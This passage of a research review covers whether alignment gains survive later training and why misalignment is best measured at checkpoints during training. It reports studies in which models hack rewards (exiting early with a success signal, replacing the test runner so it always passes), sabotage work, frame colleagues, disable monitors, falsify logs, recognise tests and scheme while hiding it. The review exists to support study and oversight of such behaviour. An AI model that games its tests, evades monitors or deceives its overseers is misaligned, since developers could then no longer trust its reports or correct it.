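| de la Fuente and Conmy | Less self-interested behaviour | SFT on the original model's answers | 12% of the gain, or 61% with midtraining |
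| Sheikh | Maths reasoning, drilled | SFT on instructions, 267 updates | Accuracy of 86.0%, down from 95.4% |
| Sheikh | Maths reasoning, drilled | SFT on instructions, 20 updates at a high rate | Accuracy of 59.3%, down from 95.4% |
| *Priming Base Models* | Software repair, from midtraining | RL, 20 steps | The whole two-point lead |

In Sheikh's experiments, 20 updates at a high learning rate did far more damage than 267 at a lower one. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate doesn't reliably measure the amount of training either. Sixty updates at the lower rate and 20 at three times that rate have the same product, but drilling caused an extra loss of 13.1 points in one case and 36.2 in the other.

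The direction of the later training probably explains part of the difference between the 84 and 12 per cent figures. In Plaut's data, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated, so rewarding helpful attempts did not consistently favour unsafe ones. The wash-out training used answers that had nothing to do with the test scenarios, but they came from a model that behaved badly in those scenarios.

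Whether later training continues the same adapter or starts a new one could by itself make one gain look more durable than another. Plaut merged the adapter into the model after safety training and trained a new one for helpfulness, while Sheikh continued training the same adapter. De la Fuente and Conmy compared these methods on one installed behaviour and found that continuing the same adapter eroded it more, though most of their curves came from single runs.

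### A comparison that would be fair

To compare later stages fairly, a developer could take one model with one established gain and train copies of it in different ways, such as SFT on instructions, SFT on the original model's answers, and RL. For each type of later training, the developer would also need a control copy that never had the earlier training, to calculate persistence with Plaut's baseline.

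The developer should test every copy at several points during the later training and record how much that training has improved performance on its own task. Suppose safety persistence is 90 per cent after RL and 60 per cent after SFT, but RL improved the new task by 2 points and SFT by 15. This comparison doesn't show that RL erodes safety less for the same improvement on the new task. It would be fairer to compare the two when each has gained 5 points on that task. The developer can also compare them at equal KL divergence from the model before the later stage, which works even when the stages have different tasks.

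Persistence is a ratio, so it is very uncertain when the original gain is small. If the three scores in the formula have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage in the denominator is $b$ and the persistence is $P$, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{b}\sqrt{1+P^2+(1-P)^2}$$

Suppose the error is 1.5 points, the advantage is 10 points and the estimated persistence is 70 per cent. The standard error of the persistence is then 19 percentage points, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 33 to 107 per cent. If the advantage is 30 points instead, the interval narrows to about 58 to 82 per cent.

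When all the models answer the same questions, a bootstrap accounts for the errors they share. In the Python code below, `earlier`, `later` and `both` are NumPy arrays with one score per question, in the same order.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
N = len(both)
ratios = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    q = rng.integers(N, size=N)       # draw questions with repeats
    base = later[q].mean()
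    ratios.append((both[q].mean() - base) / (earlier[q].mean() - base))

low, high = np.percentile(ratios, [2.5, 97.5])
```

This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Plaut also resamples the seeds and the judges, which requires repeating every stage. If the interval is very wide, or the denominator is sometimes close to zero, the developer should report the change in points instead of as a percentage.

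## Measuring alignment during training

An aligned model does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. To measure alignment, developers put a model in invented situations, such as one where it could disable the software that monitors it, and count how often it misbehaves. They usually test the finished model shortly before release.

Developers who test a model only before and after training can miss misbehaviour that rises and then falls in between. The fall could mean that later training removed the tendency, or that it taught the model to recognise the tests. If the final test does find misbehaviour, the developers won't know which training data to suspect.

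### Misalignment that appears late

Training on a narrow task sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when it appears during SFT. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of code with security flaws and, for comparison, on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and a judge scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10.

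Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint that did not score significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. By then, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average. In both runs of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, this checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. Someone who tested only the final model would have found it misaligned, but would have missed the better-behaved checkpoint from 32 steps earlier, which had nearly the same coding skill.

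These checkpoints may not have been entirely safe. In one run, the finished model scored 1.34 points worse than its counterpart, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a checkpoint could pass this test after a noticeable decline.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

In RL, a model can learn bad behaviour that nobody put in the training examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on the company's own coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. They had told it about the cheats beforehand, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

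Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights or training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. They used programming problems with three working cheats, one of which ends the program with a success signal before the tests can fail.

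When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models were instead trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the cheats, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows the percentage of the time that the Olmo models trained on these documents then misbehaved. The overall score is the average of six tests, including one where the model can frame a colleague.

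| Run | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 3.8 |

The run with the highest overall score has the lowest average on the other five tests. Its score of 12.8 therefore comes mostly from one test, so developers should plot each test separately over the course of a run. The two 7B runs differ by 26 points on framing a colleague. If each figure comes from 100 answers, which seems likely because the figures are whole numbers, the gap is 3.8 standard errors and probably reflects a real difference between the runs.

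Golechha and colleagues also trained control models using the same RL but with the cheats disabled. The 32B model that cheated was significantly more misaligned than its control. The 7B control also became more misaligned, so it is less clear how much of the cheating 7B model's score came from cheating.

Training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before RL began, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. Someone who compared only the original and final models would wrongly attribute this rise to cheating. Testing a checkpoint saved between document training and RL separates the two effects.

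For all but one run, Golechha and colleagues tested a single checkpoint, chosen just after cheating peaked. This can show whether a model that cheats is misaligned at that point, but not when the misalignment began or whether it developed later. Timing also affects measurements of cheating. In one long run, Olmo 32B learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to cheat again more reliably. A test during the collapse would have found almost no cheating.

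### Cheating without wider misalignment

Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B with RL on a wide range of coding tasks, without documents or hints, and the models discovered the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated on new tasks, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disabled a monitor, as it had before training.

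| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | RL-only experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| Source of the cheats | Documents or prompt | Documents or prompt | Found during RL |
| Tasks | The company's coding tasks | Programming problems with three cheats | Varied coding tasks with many cheats |
| Wider misalignment | Strong and consistent | Uneven, mostly in two tests | Almost none |

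The two experiments on open models disagree less than they appear to in the table. Both included GPT-OSS 120B, and Golechha and colleagues also found little misalignment in it after RL. The model's misalignment score hardly rose when the prompt described the cheats, and it fell when they combined that prompt with the documents.

The choice of model may therefore explain much of the disagreement. GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 had already been through their developers' full training, while the Olmo models came from earlier stages. Full training may teach a model to treat cheating on code as separate from other bad behaviour. But it doesn't always prevent misalignment, because both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS became misaligned after SFT on insecure code.

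The documents and prompts may also matter because they present cheating as a recognisable kind of misconduct, whereas a model that finds its own cheats may learn only a set of tricks. The variety of cheats may matter too, because a model that can always use the same three may form a more general habit than one that needs a different cheat for each task.

These experiments can't separate the explanations because they changed several things at once. A better test would train an early and a finished version of Olmo 3 on the same coding tasks, each with and without the documents. Each of the four set-ups would need several seeds and a control with the cheats disabled.

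### When a model recognises the test

A misalignment score can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe such a case in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They examined checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model, from a period of RL that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests.

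In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then has to copy its answers for a safety board, which can refuse it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned more about who might be checking, but it falsified its answers about as often at the end as at the start.

To see why an unchanged score can mislead, let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $R$ the rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and $U$ the rate in the others. The measured score is

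$$M=aR+(1-a)U$$

Suppose the score is 20 per cent at both checkpoints, and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. With $a=0.02$, $U$ is $0.20/0.98$, or 20.4 per cent. With $a=0.206$, it is $0.20/0.794$, or 25.2 per cent. The model now misbehaves more often when it doesn't recognise a test, even though its score is unchanged.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The model may wrongly decide that the test rewards obedience and then follow a harmful instruction. If $R$ were 60 per cent at both checkpoints, the same scores would mean that $U$ had fallen from about 19 to 10 per cent.

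To estimate $R$ and $U$, it is better to keep the scenario the same and change only the clues that it is a test than to sort answers by whether they mention a test. Sorting is unreliable because the model may mention tests mostly in scenarios where it would have behaved differently anyway. Golechha and colleagues tried changing the clues by adding different openings to the prompt. In a model that had learned to cheat, openings that suggested an evaluation reduced misalignment more than openings that told the model to behave well. The researchers tested only two models on small samples and aren't confident in the effect.

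OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new training method reduced o3's covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. It warns that the model's growing awareness of being tested may have affected this result.

### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

As training continues, a model's written reasoning can become a worse guide to why it behaves as it does. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, it did so 95.2 per cent of the time at the end of capability training and 0.7 per cent of the time in the released version. Over the same period, the share of answers with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Anyone who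 tested only the released version would miss both drops and have no reason to raise this question.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what models write with their internal activity. A probe, which is a simple calculation on that activity, was used to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. At its best layer, the probe did clearly better than chance in all six open models. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

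They also followed Olmo 3 through its training stages. At least a weak sign of awareness appeared in 0.9 per cent of the 32B model's answers after pretraining, 3.4 per cent after SFT and 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning model. The probe also worked better after SFT, but its performance changed little after that. Its success doesn't prove that the models know when someone is testing them, because benchmark questions differ from user requests in topic and style, and the probe may have picked up those differences.

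The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures a model's prompted awareness of testing by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones, and separately counts how often the model mentions testing without being asked. If a later checkpoint mentions tests less often but identifies them just as well, the developer shouldn't conclude that the model has become less aware of being tested.

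### Assessing a whole training run

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposed in 2026 that outside experts assess whole training runs. Its main concern is scheming, where a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. A scheming model escapes detection if it misbehaves only when nobody can catch it and its reasoning doesn't reveal why.

The proposal argues that scheming would be easier to detect during training than afterwards. A model that is still learning to deceive its trainers would probably have to reason about it in writing and would sometimes misjudge when it was safe to misbehave. Further training would punish the visible mistakes, and pressure to keep answers short could remove the written reasoning. Apollo Research estimates a chance of roughly 50 per cent or more that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder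 to detect afterwards. This estimate is based on judgement, and Apollo itself plans to carry out assessments during training.

The proposal describes three kinds of access:

| Access | What the assessors examine | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Intermediate models and their written reasoning | When a behaviour appeared or disappeared |
| Data inspections | SFT examples, RL tasks, answers and rewards | Whether training rewarded the behaviour |
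| Process reviews | Records of what the developer changed and why | Whether the developer trained away warning signs |

Process reviews matter because a developer who sees a warning sign may change the data and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Each correction can be reasonable, but after many of them the developer may have selected a model that still has the problem and no longer triggers the warnings.

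#### Confidentiality

Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A developer can protect large datasets by having assessors work on its computers and limiting how much data leaves them. These measures don't protect an algorithm that someone can describe in a sentence, so Apollo Research suggests confidentiality agreements. It also suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

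Confidentiality can also limit what the public learns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its negotiations.

#### Cost

Assessors can examine earlier checkpoints while training continues, which avoids the delay to release that testing a finished model can cause. However, running the same test on ten checkpoints takes ten times as much computing as running it on one, and inspecting data also takes up the developer's staff time. Assessors can reduce this work by running a small set of tests throughout training and examining closely only the stretches where a score changes.

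#### Weak tests

Nobody has a confirmed example of a model that learned to scheme in ordinary training, so assessors can't check their methods against one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Testing more checkpoints doesn't solve this, because a test that misses scheming at one checkpoint may miss it at all of them. Researchers could plant a hidden behaviour in a training run and see whether assessors find it, but success would show only that they can find behaviours of that kind.

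### The first agreements

Developers have begun to give outsiders some of this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

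*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes agreements that OpenAI made with four organisations in November 2026. METR will examine checkpoints, answers from training and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo Research will have a team of six spend four months studying selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. These terms include parts of all three kinds of access that Apollo proposed.

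The assessors' access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees it hasn't approved. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. These limits are serious for a process review because the official record may leave out why a developer made a change.

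### Which questions need earlier checkpoints

Testing the final model is enough for behaviour that is easy to provoke. If an early checkpoint used slurs and the released model doesn't, even when testers try hard to provoke it, the early checkpoint hardly matters to users. Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1 per cent. That limit applies only to situations similar to the tests, and only if the model behaves in them as it did when tested.

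| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How often does the released model misbehave in these tests? | Final model |
| Can testers get around its safeguards? | Final model |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | A checkpoint from before the safeguards |
| When did the misbehaviour begin, and did reward hacking come first? | Checkpoints throughout the run |
| Did the model become more likely to recognise tests? | The same awareness tests at several checkpoints |
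| Did training reward the misbehaviour? | Answers and rewards from training |
| Did reward hacking cause the misbehaviour? | A control run with the hacks disabled |

To find out when a behaviour began, a developer has to decide before the run which checkpoints to save and which tests to use. Suppose reward hacking passes 10 per cent at step 200 and sabotage rises from 1 to 12 per cent between steps 300 and 400. With saved checkpoints, the developer can inspect the training data from those steps, repair the faulty grader and resume from step 200 or earlier. If only the final checkpoint remains, the developer can still measure the sabotage but would have to repeat the run to find out when it began.
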